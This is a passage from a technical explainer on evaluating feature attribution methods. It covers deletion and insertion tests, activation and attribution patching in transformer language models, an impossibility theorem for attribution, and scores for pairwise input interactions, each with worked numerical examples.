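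Suppose the rule is an AND or OR of three relevant inputs (R), and there are two irrelevant inputs (I). All five are true. Deletion sets them to false one by one, while insertion starts with all five false and sets them back to true one by one. The table shows how many steps each test takes to change the output. Fewer steps are better in every column.

| Ranking | AND, deletion | AND, insertion | OR, deletion | OR, insertion |
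|---|---|---|---|---|
| R R R I I | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| R R I I R | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| R I I R R | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| I I R R R | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Under AND, deleting the first relevant input removes the whole effect, so the deletion test doesn't measure the order of the rest. The first three rankings get the same result, although their top-3 scores are 1, 2/3 and 1/3. Under OR, the output doesn't change until the last relevant input is deleted. The test then separates the perfect ranking from the other three, but doesn't separate those three from each other.

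The insertion test has the opposite limitations. Together, the two tests reveal the positions of the first and last relevant inputs but not the middle one, so they still don't distinguish the second ranking from the third.

Wang, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretations*, describe the difference in terms of necessity and sufficiency. When an AND is true, each input is necessary for that result, and when an OR is true, each true input is sufficient for it. Rankings score well on deletion tests when they put necessary inputs first, and on insertion tests when they put sufficient inputs first. None of the methods they tested on image classifiers was best at both.

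Deleting the highest-scoring inputs first gives different information from insertion, as the table shows. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, derive that deletion and insertion are equivalent if both use the same replacement value, but their formula deletes the lowest-scoring inputs first, which is insertion run backwards.

XOR causes a worse problem, because the deletion test can give a wrong ranking a better score than the correct one. Suppose there are two relevant inputs (R) and two irrelevant inputs (I), all true, so XOR is false. The network's confidence in "false" is 1 at the start, 0 after one relevant input is deleted, and 1 again after both are deleted. The correct ranking, R R I I, produces the values 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The ranking R I I R produces 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, which has a smaller area under the curve and therefore scores better.

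Møller and colleagues score a method by its insertion area minus its deletion area. In this XOR example, that difference is zero for every ranking. The output depends only on whether exactly one relevant input is present, so removing the first few inputs in the ranking gives the same output as adding them.

### Grading occlusion by deletion

Occlusion deletes one input and keeps the others. A test that deletes each input separately and compares the drops in output with a method's scores is therefore comparing that method with occlusion. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls this a logic trap because the test measures how similar two attribution methods are, not whether either is faithful to the model.

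Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, prove that occlusion gets the best possible result on a test that correlates scores with the effects of single deletions, and on a test of whether deleting the top-scoring word changes the decision. They ask why anyone who accepts such a test as the measure of quality would use any other method.

Comparing attributions with the drops from separate deletions can be unfair to integrated gradients. Take the function x₁x₂x₃ + 0.5x₄, with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero. Occlusion's scores equal these drops, so their rank correlation with the drops is 1. Integrated gradients rank x₄ first instead of last, so their rank correlation is −1, although their scores are also correct.

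The advantage doesn't automatically extend to tests that delete several inputs. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) suggests that Value Zeroing, a method that zeroes features inside a language model, should in theory be the upper bound on deletion and insertion tests of the predicted probability. That is true for the first deletion if the test removes the same thing as the method, but not in general for later ones. When an OR is true and its inputs are redundant, single removals give every input a score of zero, so they provide no useful order for deleting the inputs together.

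### What joint removal repairs

The main argument for deletion tests is that they require no ground truth. For most trained networks nobody knows which inputs are relevant, so without deletion tests there is often no numerical test at all. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted to avoid judging explanations by what people expect to see, since a network may use something else. Sarpong and Commey also see an advantage in requiring only the model and the attribution.

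Deletion tests can also remove inputs jointly, which reveals redundancy. Zhou and Shah give the example of the review "This movie is great, superb and beautiful." Deleting one adjective may change nothing because the other two are enough. Deleting all three should change the prediction, so a method that ranks all three highly can score well on a joint test.

Occlusion is also no longer guaranteed to score best when a test deletes several inputs together. On a classifier of film reviews, Zhou and Shah averaged the drop in output over all stages of deletion, from no words to the whole sentence. The average drop was 0.682 for LIME, 0.612 for SHAP, 0.525 for integrated gradients, 0.509 for occlusion, 0.327 for the gradient and 0.218 for a random ranking.

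For x₁x₂x₃ + 0.5x₄, joint deletion reverses the result and favors integrated gradients over occlusion. In occlusion's order, the outputs after each deletion are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. In integrated gradients' order, they are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which has a smaller total. The best order deletes one factor of the product first and then x₄, which gives 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.

For insertion, the best order starts with x₄, the most useful single input to keep, but the best set of three is x₁, x₂ and x₃. This violates a condition that Møller and colleagues call monotonicity, which requires each best set to contain the next smaller one. When a product violates it, no ranking can be best at every stage. They point out that any single map of importance implicitly assumes monotonicity, which they consider unrealistic for many real models.

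A test can instead remove a group of inputs at once. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) measures the drop after removing the k highest-scoring inputs together. For a true OR with three relevant inputs, removing the top three has an effect only if all three are correct. For AND, removing one correct input is enough to produce the full drop, so joint removal can check whether a method found all the redundant inputs, but not whether it found all the inputs that are each necessary.

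### The replacement value

Every deletion test must put something in place of what it removes, and this choice can make the test circular again by favoring a method that removes words the same way. Ju and colleagues compared three methods on a sentence classifier, removing up to 20 percent of the words. When the test deleted words, the method that deletes words one at a time scored best, at 0.541 against 0.477 for Marg, which replaces each word with likely alternatives. When the test used likely replacements, Marg scored higher, at 0.391 to 0.378. The third method, HEDGE, scored best when the test replaced unimportant words with padding.

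Changing what replaces the deleted pixels doesn't always change which attribution method scores best. For one image classifier, Møller and colleagues replaced pixels with noise, zeros or a blurred image, and three methods kept the same order each time, although their scores changed considerably. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) sensibly fills removed pixels with the average colour of the dataset, so that the test doesn't use the same black baseline as integrated gradients.

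Removing inputs can also produce examples unlike the network's training data, so its output may fall because the input is strange, not because useful information is missing. ROAR addresses this by training a new network on the data with those inputs removed. But, as with the cloud networks, retraining doesn't show what the original network used.

Retraining also lets a network infer the answer from which inputs are missing, much as a hidden switch column could serve as a signal in INVASE. Schwenke and Atzmueller found signs of this when they hid every input that scored no higher than the highest-scoring irrelevant input. Their retrained networks were 22 to 54 percentage points more accurate than the remaining values logically allowed. Allowing for good guesses reduced the gap to between 4 and 21 points.

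Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024), in *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, hid low-scoring inputs first because removing high-scoring ones can leave redundant information behind. They calculated that an ideal saliency map would let them hide at least 80 percent of the inputs without any loss of accuracy when AND or OR joins the groups, but only 40 percent when XOR does.

### Searching for the best ranking

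If deletion and insertion tests define a good explanation, one can search directly for the ranking that scores best on them. Zhou and Shah built rankings one word at a time, keeping the 100 best partial rankings at each step. Their search scored 0.740 on joint deletion, ahead of LIME's 0.682, and also did well on average on several tests it hadn't optimised for.

Møller and colleagues trained a network to produce such rankings directly. Its insertion area exceeded its deletion area by an average of 0.494 across four image classifiers, compared with 0.374 for integrated gradients and 0.294 for the gradient. It ranked first on three classifiers and fifth on the other.

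These are improvements at predicting what happens when inputs are deleted in a given order. Whether they also find the relevant inputs depends on the function. In the XOR example, a search for the smallest deletion area would choose R I I R over the correct ranking, and a more thorough search would make this mistake more reliably.

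## Language models: estimating the effect of removing a component

Deletion tests remove words or pixels from a model's input. Researchers also often remove parts of a language model itself to find out which ones produced an output. Interactions matter here too, because these models multiply internal signals by each other.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its layers repeatedly update a list of numbers for each token. Within a layer, attention heads move information between tokens. Each head computes a query q, a key k and a value v from every token's numbers. Its output for token t is

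Σₛ wₜₛ × vₛ, where the weights wₜₛ are the softmax of the scores qₜ · kₛ

The head computes a score by multiplying the query of token t by the key of token s, entry by entry, and adding up the results. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then multiplies each value by its weight, so the result of one multiplication becomes a factor in another.

The rest of the layer, called the MLP, processes each token separately. In many recent models, including Qwen2 and Gemma 2, it contains gated units, which compute two signals from the same token and multiply them. If either signal is near zero, the unit outputs very little.

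### Activation patching and attribution patching

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses two prompts in which a model has to name a city's country, one about Barcelona and one about Beijing. Activation patching is occlusion inside the model, with another prompt as the baseline. The researcher runs the model on the Barcelona prompt but replaces one component's output, its activation, with its activation from the Beijing prompt. The rest of the model runs as usual, and the researcher records how much less probable "Spain" becomes.

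Each replacement requires another run of the model. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has about 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed for language models in 2022, estimates all the effects at once:

(activation on the second prompt − activation on the first) × gradient on the first prompt

The gradient is the derivative of the output measure with respect to the activation. The calculation takes two forward runs and one backward run, regardless of the number of components. Apart from its sign, the estimate is gradient times input with the second prompt as the baseline.

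### When both factors change

Suppose a gated unit computes a × b. On the first prompt, a is 2 and b is 3, so the output is 6. On the second, both are 1, so the output is 1.

| Replacement | Actual change | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| a alone | −3 | −3 |
| b alone | −4 | −4 |
| An earlier component that determines both | −5 | −7 |

The gradient gives the exact effect of replacing a single factor, because a product is linear in each factor. The two single effects add up to −7, but replacing both factors changes the output by −5. The difference is the joint term, (−1) × (−2) = 2, which the gradient estimate for an earlier component omits.

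Both signals in a gated unit come from the same token, so most earlier components that affect one also affect the other. The error in the estimate is small when the changes are small. If both signals fall by 10 percent, their product falls by 19 percent and the estimated fall is 20 percent. If both fall to zero, the product falls by 100 percent, but the estimated fall is 200 percent.

Attribution patching can also underestimate an effect. Researchers sometimes start from the second prompt and insert activations from the first, to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the output. Suppose both factors are zero on the second prompt. Inserting one factor alone has no effect, but inserting the earlier component raises the product from 0 to 6. The gradient is zero there, so attribution patching gives the component an estimated effect of zero. Kramár and colleagues found that their method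 did notably worse in this direction on one task, and had no satisfactory explanation. Such products could be part of the reason, although nobody seems to have tested that.

### Components that the gradient misses

Kramár and colleagues looked for important components that get low scores from attribution patching. They tested Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and found two common causes of these low scores.

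One cause is saturated attention. If only one token's key changes, that token's attention weight follows an S-shaped curve as its score changes, and the curve is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose the token's score is 6 above the combined level of the others on the first prompt and 6 below it after the replacement. Its weight drops from 0.998 to 0.002. The slope at the starting point is about 0.0025, so for a 12-point fall in score the gradient estimate is a drop of 0.03, more than thirty times too small.

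The error comes from the softmax between the two multiplications in the attention head. The multiplications themselves add none, because the score changes in exact proportion to the key when the query is fixed, and the output changes in exact proportion to the weights when the values are fixed. The correction therefore recalculates the attention weights with the replaced key or query and applies the gradient only to the steps after that. Doing this for all keys and queries takes less compute than two forward passes.

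The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers, which can have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 percent, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

The repair, GradDrop, repeats the backward run once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Suppose a model has 12 layers and the indirect effect passes through just one layer after the component's own. Blocking that later layer gives an estimate of 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and the other ten runs give 0.1 each. Kramár and colleagues divide the sum by the number of layers minus one, which gives 11/11 = 1. The component no longer looks unimportant,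 though the estimate matches the true effect exactly only because of the numbers in this example.

They checked the cancellation explanation on the three neurons that GradDrop improved most. For two, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total effect, which is what cancellation would produce. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between two indirect routes.

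AtP\* is attribution patching with both repairs. To compare methods, the team counted the model runs needed to find the most important components and confirm them by activation patching. Ordinary attribution patching needed fewer runs than testing components one by one, in random groups or in blocks. AtP\* needed fewer still, mainly by finding the last few important components that the ordinary version had ranked too low. The team plotted the number of runs for each model and task but gave no single figure for the overall speed-up.

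For attention components on the Barcelona prompt, most of the improvement came from recalculating the attention weights. GradDrop helped less when the team averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another. The team therefore recommends the full AtP\* for single pairs of prompts. Over many prompts, it recommends recalculating the attention weights without GradDrop for attention components, and the ordinary method for neurons.

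All these comparisons use the effect of a single replacement as the ground truth. That effect can be close to zero for a component that matters if a later component compensates for its loss, just as changing one of two true inputs to OR leaves the output true. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

They also offer a check for missed components, which replaces random groups of components and compares the results for groups that include a given component with the results for groups that don't. If components interact in pairs, the estimate for each component is off by the sum of its interactions with all the others, multiplied by the share of components replaced. They replaced 1 or 3 percent at a time, so an interaction with one partner adds little error, but interactions with thousands of partners could add up.

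### Half the credit for each factor

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which did well on the images of squares and circles, requires the scores in each layer to add up to the same total (*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, 2025). Gradient times input breaks this rule at a gated unit because it gives each factor the full product, which doubles the total. After three such units in a row, the total can be eight times too large.

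The half-rule corrects this by giving each factor half the credit. AttnLRP (2024), a version for transformers, splits the product of attention weights and values the same way. These rules take little compute to apply. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) calculates the scores as gradient times input in a single backward pass, with small changes to how the gradient flows through certain layers.

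For a product of two factors, the half-rule divides the credit equally, as integrated gradients and the Shapley value do. With more factors, the result depends on how the network groups them. If it computes x₁x₂x₃ as (x₁x₂) × x₃, the half-rule gives x₃ a half and the other two a quarter each, while integrated gradients and the Shapley value give each a third. A network that computed x₁ × (x₂x₃) would have the same outputs but get different scores.

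*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses these rules to estimate the results of activation patching. It multiplies the difference between two activations by a coefficient from relevance propagation instead of by the gradient. The table compares the two estimates for a gated unit when an earlier component reduces both factors by the same percentage.

| Fall in each factor | Fall in the product | Gradient estimate | Half-rule estimate |
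|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 200% | 100% |

The half-rule is exact when the replacement removes both factors completely, but for small changes it gives about half the true effect. In this example, it is more accurate than the gradient only when both factors fall by more than half. Averaging the gradient over the whole change, as integrated gradients does, would be exact in every row, but it takes more runs.

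Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. They correlated the estimates from RelP and attribution patching with the results of activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts with the names swapped. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. RelP also did better on the other seven models, with smaller gains for attention outputs.

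The half-rule can't explain the result for GPT-2, because GPT-2 has no gated units. Two of RelP's other rules are more likely causes. One concerns GELU, the function GPT-2 applies to each neuron. GELU multiplies x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal number is below x. At x = −0.75 its output is −0.17 but its slope is almost zero, so the gradient gives an estimated contribution of almost zero. RelP holds Φ(x) constant, which gives a slope of 0.23. Multiplying that by x gives the correct contribution, −0.17.

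The other rule concerns normalisation, which divides a list of activations by its overall size. Doubling every activation leaves the result unchanged, so gradient times input adds up to zero however much the activations matter. RelP treats the size as a constant. Kramár and colleagues calculated when this helps in a model that only normalises. Holding the size constant reduced the error when the new activations had the same size as the old ones but pointed in a very different direction, and mostly increased it when the new and old activations were close. This may be why RelP gains most on large components, where replacing one changes a lot at once.

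Qwen2 and Gemma 2 do have gated units, and RelP beat attribution patching on them too. But RelP applied all its rules together, so the comparison doesn't show how much the half-rule contributed. A correlation also ignores the overall size of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were half as large as it should be.

In a second test, on subject-verb agreement, internal features selected with RelP preserved the model's behaviour about as well as those selected with integrated gradients. Integrated gradients needed ten steps per example, while RelP needed only one backward pass. For large models, the reduction in computation may matter more than which convention is used to divide credit for a product among its factors.

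### Learning which components to keep

The methods so far score components by replacing them one at a time, or by estimating the result. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, published in September, instead learn a ranking by replacing many components together. Each component has a score s, which starts at zero, and training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random number k of components to keep.
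2. Give each component a weight between 0 and 1, using an S-shaped function of s + c. The constant c makes the weights add up to k.
3. Run the model with every component set to a mixture of its normal activation and its activation on a second prompt. The weight determines how much of the normal activation remains.
4. Change the scores slightly so that the model does better at giving the answer to the first prompt.

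Because k varies, one set of scores has to work for both small and large groups. The name refers to Russian nesting dolls, since the components kept at one size are also kept at every larger size.

At the start, all the scores are equal, so every component has the same weight, k divided by the number of components. Increasing k then moves all the components together from the second prompt to the first, much like the straight-line path in integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues prove that, under the simplest training rule, the first step is, on average, a weighted form of integrated gradients. Later steps differ from integrated gradients because the gradient for each component depends on which others the mask tends to keep.

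This lets the method respond to interactions, but it still produces a single ranking. For x₁x₂x₃ + 0.5x₄, no ranking is best at every group size. With all inputs at 1, starting with x₄ gives outputs of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for the first three sizes, while starting with x₁, x₂ and x₃ gives 0, 0 and 1. If all sizes count equally, x₄ should come first, even though the best group of three excludes it. This conflict may be rare in language models, since two older methods that learn a separate mask for each size found groups that were almost nested.

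Arora and colleagues tested Matryoshka attribution on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four models and tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked components, replaces the rest, and measures how strongly the model favours the right answer over the alternative. This is scaled so that 0 corresponds to keeping no components and 1 to the full model, then averaged over different numbers of kept components. On the official leaderboard, where components are the connections between parts of the model, Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 and the runner-up scored 1.95. It also did significantly better than every baseline the team tuned themselves, including activation patching, integrated gradients and AttnLRP.

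A ranking that reproduced the full model perfectly at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the selected groups favoured the right answer much more strongly than the full model did, presumably because the ranking left out components that oppose it. That is a good result if the goal is to find components that support an answer, but the groups don't reproduce the model's behaviour faithfully. Arora and colleagues point out this flaw in the score, and also that large groups dominate the average. A random ranking gets about 0.25 because the largest groups contain nearly all the components.

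They therefore added a second measure, compactness, which counts how often the model still prefers the right answer, with more weight on small groups. On this measure the advantage nearly disappeared. Matryoshka attribution was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the type of component. Training with more small values of k put it ahead but somewhat worsened its first score.

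The rankings disagreed much more about MLPs than about attention heads. AttnLRP, activation patching and the learned masks gave similar rankings, while the weaker gradient methods differed from them. These results agree with RelP's larger gains on MLP outputs. But the benchmark has no ground truth for which components are relevant, so it has the same limits as a deletion test.

### An impossibility theorem

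Arora and colleagues also claim that a theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) does not apply to their method. The theorem is about what a model would do if one input changed within some distance of its current value. For example, someone refused a loan might ask whether a higher income would help, and a doctor might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

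It applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that when a function is a sum of single-input terms, each input gets the score its term would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, but the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME do not.

The baseline also has to include values outside the neighbourhood, as an all-black image usually does. The class of possible models has to contain functions that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Moderate-sized neural networks meet this second condition, but linear models don't.

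Under these conditions, take any two behaviours near the current input, such as rising and falling. No test that uses only the attribution scores can guarantee a better result than guessing between them. In symbols:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity are the test's success rates on the two behaviours, each measured on the model in the class for which that rate is lowest. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both.

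An example with one input shows the main idea of the proof. Let x = 1, with a baseline of 0. The first function is f(x) = x. The second rises in a straight line from 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then falls with a slope of −1, reaching 1 at x = 1. Completeness gives x a score of 1 in both cases, but a small increase in x raises the first function and lowers the second. The gradients at x = 1 are 1 and −1, which give the correct direction of change for each function. With more inputs, linearity allows the same construction for each input separately.

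The proof doesn't depend on inputs being multiplied, so the problem isn't specific to interactions. It also affects methods the theorem doesn't cover. Occlusion isn't complete in general, but with one input it also gives f(1) − f(0), so it can't distinguish these two functions either. The gradient, by contrast, is reliable for small enough changes, but the slope at one point doesn't determine the effect of larger ones.

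"No better than guessing" describes the worst case, so a test could be right about almost every model in practice and still fail by this standard. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, training ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether the scores could be used to tell which way an input should move and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on images.

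Part of the result for direction follows from the test's rule that a positive score means increasing the input raises the output. As in the Lorenz comparison, multiplying by the difference from an average baseline reverses the score's sign for inputs below the average, so the sign would be misleading about half the time even for a linear model. A baseline at each input's minimum avoids this, and integrated gradients generally did better with that baseline. Subtler uses of the scores might have done better still, but the theorem rules out any guarantee.

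A success on one known product doesn't refute the theorem. For air with 10 grams of vapour per kilogram and a wind of 20 metres per second, the transport, humidity times wind, is 200. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each input a score of 100. Both inputs are relevant, and more of either raises the transport. But a different function could add 10 times the humidity to a wind term that climbs to 110 at 18 metres per second and then falls to 90 at 22. It has the same output of 200 and the same two scores, yet slightly more wind lowers its output. We know that more wind raises the transport only because we know the formula.

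Attribution scores can also help find relevant positions despite the theorem. With fixed baseline values, integrated gradients and the Shapley value give zero to any input that the function doesn't use. A nonzero score therefore proves that the function uses the input somewhere, even if the output is flat near the input's current value.

Arora and colleagues give two reasons why the theorem doesn't cover Matryoshka attribution. The first is that the method produces only an ordering, so completeness doesn't constrain it. This is true, but it's a weak reason to use the method, because the theorem doesn't cover a random ordering either. The second, which they consider more important, is that the method optimises a chosen task directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues had recommended. This makes it a good choice for that task, but gives no guarantee for other questions about the model.

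Bilodeau and colleagues instead propose running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. Suppose the output can change no faster than the input, and we want to detect an effect of more than 1 percent from changes of up to 5 percent. By their formula, five runs have about a 92 percent chance of detecting it when one input changes. When ten inputs change together, they estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 runs to have a chance above 90 percent, because the effect may appear only at particular combinations of the ten values.

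## Scoring pairs and groups of inputs

A summary that covers one input at a time can easily miss an effect that appears only at particular combinations of values. A common example is the partial dependence curve, which shows the model's average output when we fix one input at each of its values in turn while the other inputs vary as they do in the data. Suppose a model computes x₁x₂ and both inputs have a mean of zero. If we fix x₁ at 3, the output is 3x₂, which averages zero. The average is also zero at every other value of x₁, and the same is true for x₂, so both curves are flat.

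Shapley values for single rows do reflect the product. If the inputs are independent and absent inputs are replaced with values from the data, each input gets half of x₁x₂. But at any given value of x₁, these scores also average to zero, so a curve drawn through them is flat too.

### Curves that hide a product

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measure how much partial dependence curves can convey about a model. They add up the curves for all inputs, adjust only the overall level, and check how well the sum reproduces the model's outputs on new data. They also prove that when the inputs are independent, no other sum of one-input functions comes closer to the model on average, so whatever the curves miss is due to interactions.

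The test used 2,000 synthetic rows with eight normally distributed inputs. The target combined a sum of one-input terms with a weighted sum of products, x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + 0.8x₅x₆. As the weight on the products increased, the additive share of the variance, which is the most that perfect one-input curves could explain, fell from 100 percent to about 25 percent.

Rescaling the curves didn't help, since a flat curve stays flat whatever we multiply it by. When the researchers used a regression to fit a multiplier for each curve, the explained variance changed by at most 0.4 percent of its value for three of the four types of model, whatever the weight of the products. For random forests it fell by 1.5 to 4.1 percent.

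Correlated inputs complicate this result. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation 0.85. They usually have similar values, so their product is close to half of x₁² + x₂², and the best sum of one-input functions explains about 97 percent of its variation. The partial dependence curves are no longer the best additive summary. They are still flat because they combine each value of x₁ with values of x₂ from the whole dataset. On 13 real datasets, 48 percent of the results for other explanation methods exceeded the limit that would apply to independent inputs.

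The real datasets also suggest that pure products are unusual in ordinary tables. The summed partial dependence curves explained 70 percent of the variance in the models' outputs, and the summed SHAP curves explained 80 percent. On the classification tasks, an additive model fitted directly to the data ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 90.0 percent of the time, compared with 91.7 percent for the full models. These results don't prove that the underlying rules are nearly additive, because a product of correlated inputs can also look additive.

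A curve can also be flat when only one factor averages zero. Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, use the function

x₁² × x₂ × (1 + x₃)

where x₃ has a mean of −1, so 1 + x₃ averages zero. The inputs are independent, and the curve for x₁ is flat even though x₁ has a strong quadratic effect in almost every row. Every model they fitted to data from this function had a nearly flat curve for x₁.

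The curve for x₃ isn't flat, because x₁² and x₂ don't average zero. With the means and variances in the example, the one-input curves together explain only about 10 percent of the variance. Interactions between pairs of inputs add 44 percent, and the remaining 46 percent depends on all three inputs at once.

Liu and Hiabu's remedy is a new type of model that fits a sum of products of one-input functions. Each product has its own curves, and the model keeps its positive and negative products separate so they can't cancel. This recovers the quadratic shape for x₁. On a dataset of Californian house prices, the model's typical error was about $49,400, compared with $45,000 for the best ensemble of decision trees. The main drawback is that the curves describe the new model, not the one someone wanted to explain. Different sets of one-input functions can also fit the same data equally well.

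### Three ways to score a pair

Explaining an existing model requires a score for the pair itself. The simplest is the difference that came to 200 for the moist air:

f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

For x₁x₂ with a baseline of zero, this difference is the whole product. If there are other inputs, we also have to choose their values. In x₁x₂x₃, the difference for x₁ and x₂ is the whole product when x₃ has its actual value, but zero when x₃ is set to its baseline.

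The **Shapley interaction index** averages over these choices. Write Δᵢⱼ(S) for the pair difference when the inputs in a set S have their actual values and the remaining ones are at baseline. With n inputs, the index is

Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × Δᵢⱼ(S), summed over all sets S without i and j

where |S| is the number of inputs in S. For x₁x₂, the only such set is the empty one. Its weight is 1, so the pair scores x₁x₂. For x₁x₂x₃, the sets for the pair x₁ and x₂ are the empty one and the one containing x₃, each with a weight of one half. Only the second has a nonzero difference, so the pair scores half of the product.

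**Second-order integrated gradients** apply the method twice. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, treat an input's integrated gradients score as a new function and attribute that function to the inputs. For two different inputs, the result is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ st × ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ ds dt, with the derivative evaluated at x′ + st(x − x′)

The formulas are the same as in *Explaining Explanations*. For x₁x₂ with a zero baseline, the mixed derivative is 1 and the average of st is 1/4, so the score is x₁x₂/4. The pair gets this score twice, once for each order, and the other half of the product is split equally between x₁ paired with itself and x₂ paired with itself. An additive function also has these self-paired entries, so you can't conclude from them that an input has an effect of its own.

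The table gives the score of one pair in each product, as a share of the output.

| Score, with a baseline of zero | x₁x₂ | x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Pair difference, other input at baseline | 1 | 0 |
| Pair difference, other input at actual value | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1 | 1/2 |
| Second-order integrated gradients, both entries | 1/2 | 2/9 |

None of the pair scores can represent the three-way product as a three-way interaction. k-SII, a version of the Shapley index, shows the problem clearly because its scores must add up to the output. At second order, it calculates an input's own effect by subtracting half of the input's pair scores from its Shapley value. For x₁x₂, this correctly leaves no effect for either input alone. For x₁x₂x₃, each of the three pairs gets half of the product and each input gets minus one sixth of it. These scores add up to the right total, but they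 describe pair and single-input effects that the function doesn't contain.

Butler and colleagues tested second- and third-order scores on a function with interactions of several sizes:

3x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₅x₆ + x₆x₇x₈

They drew 500 rows with inputs between 0 and 1, added a little noise, and fitted a Gaussian process, a flexible regression model. In their charts, the second-order and third-order scores match the structure of the true function. They report no error figures.

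The second-order scores connect x₆, x₇ and x₈ in three pairs, as they would if the function contained x₆x₇ + x₆x₈ + x₇x₈ instead of the triple product. The third-order score for all three inputs distinguishes these cases because it is zero for a sum of pairs. But the second-order scores for pairs within a triple are small. With a baseline of zero, the average score on the true function is 0.014 for x₆ with x₇, compared with 0.063 for x₅ with x₆. A model with slightly larger errors could hide the connection between x₆ and x₇.

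### Recovering known pairs

Oh's benchmark compares methods for scoring pairs of inputs, first on eight known functions and then on models fitted to data from those functions. The eight inputs are all between 0 and 1.

| Scenario | Function |
|---|---|
| Additive | x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − x₄ |
| Pair | x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄ |
| Suppressor | 2x₁ − 5x₁x₂ + x₃ |
| Two pairs | 3x₁x₂ − 3x₃x₄ + x₅ |
| XOR | XOR of x₁ and x₂, plus 0.5x₃ |
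| Three-way | 10x₁x₂x₃ |
| Conditional | 4x₁x₂ if x₅ > 0.5, otherwise x₁ |
| Correlated | same as "Pair", but x₁ and x₃ are correlated |

Oh's method, localized CBFI, calculates the pair difference with all other inputs at their actual values. It averages this difference over 200 background rows, which supply the values for removed inputs. The alternatives are k-SII and TreeSHAP interaction values, which can be calculated exactly but only for decision trees. Each method ranks the 28 possible pairs in every test row. The table shows the top-k score for pairs in percent, averaged over the seven scenarios with interactions. When only one pair is correct, guessing would score about 4 percent.

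| Explained function | Localized CBFI | k-SII | TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 99.8 | 100 | – |
| Random forest | 89.1 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| XGBoost | 91.1 | 94.3 | 91.2 |
| Neural network | 85.6 | 94.8 | – |

Almost all the errors appear only with fitted models. The method matters too, because k-SII did better than the other two on the same models. Oh attributes the difference mainly to sampling noise in the scenarios with several interactions. When Oh averaged each method's scores over the test rows, all three ranked the correct pairs first in every scenario.

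Part of the loss on single rows may not be a real error, because a pair that matters to the function can have almost no effect in a particular row. For 5x₃x₄, the expected pair difference is 5(x₃ − 0.5)(x₄ − 0.5), since the background values average 0.5. It is close to zero whenever either input is close to 0.5. In roughly a fifth of rows, its magnitude is below 0.05 standard deviations of the output, which is about the size of the largest spurious scores that localized CBFI produced on fitted models.

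An older measure, Friedman's H-statistic, gives each pair one score for the whole dataset. It found all the correct pairs for the true functions and the random forests, but only 54 percent for XGBoost and 15 percent for the neural network. It took about 110 seconds per random forest. For one row of data, localized CBFI and k-SII took about 2 seconds to score all the pairs in a random forest, and TreeSHAP took about a quarter of a second.

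When inputs are correlated, taking values from any background row can create unrealistic combinations, so Oh also tried taking them only from similar rows. This made the results worse in the correlated scenario, with top-k scores of 79 percent for the random forest and 84 percent for the other two models. The score on the true function was still 100 percent. Oh doesn't list the ordinary version's scores for this scenario separately, so the size of the drop is unclear.

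### What the sign of a pair score means

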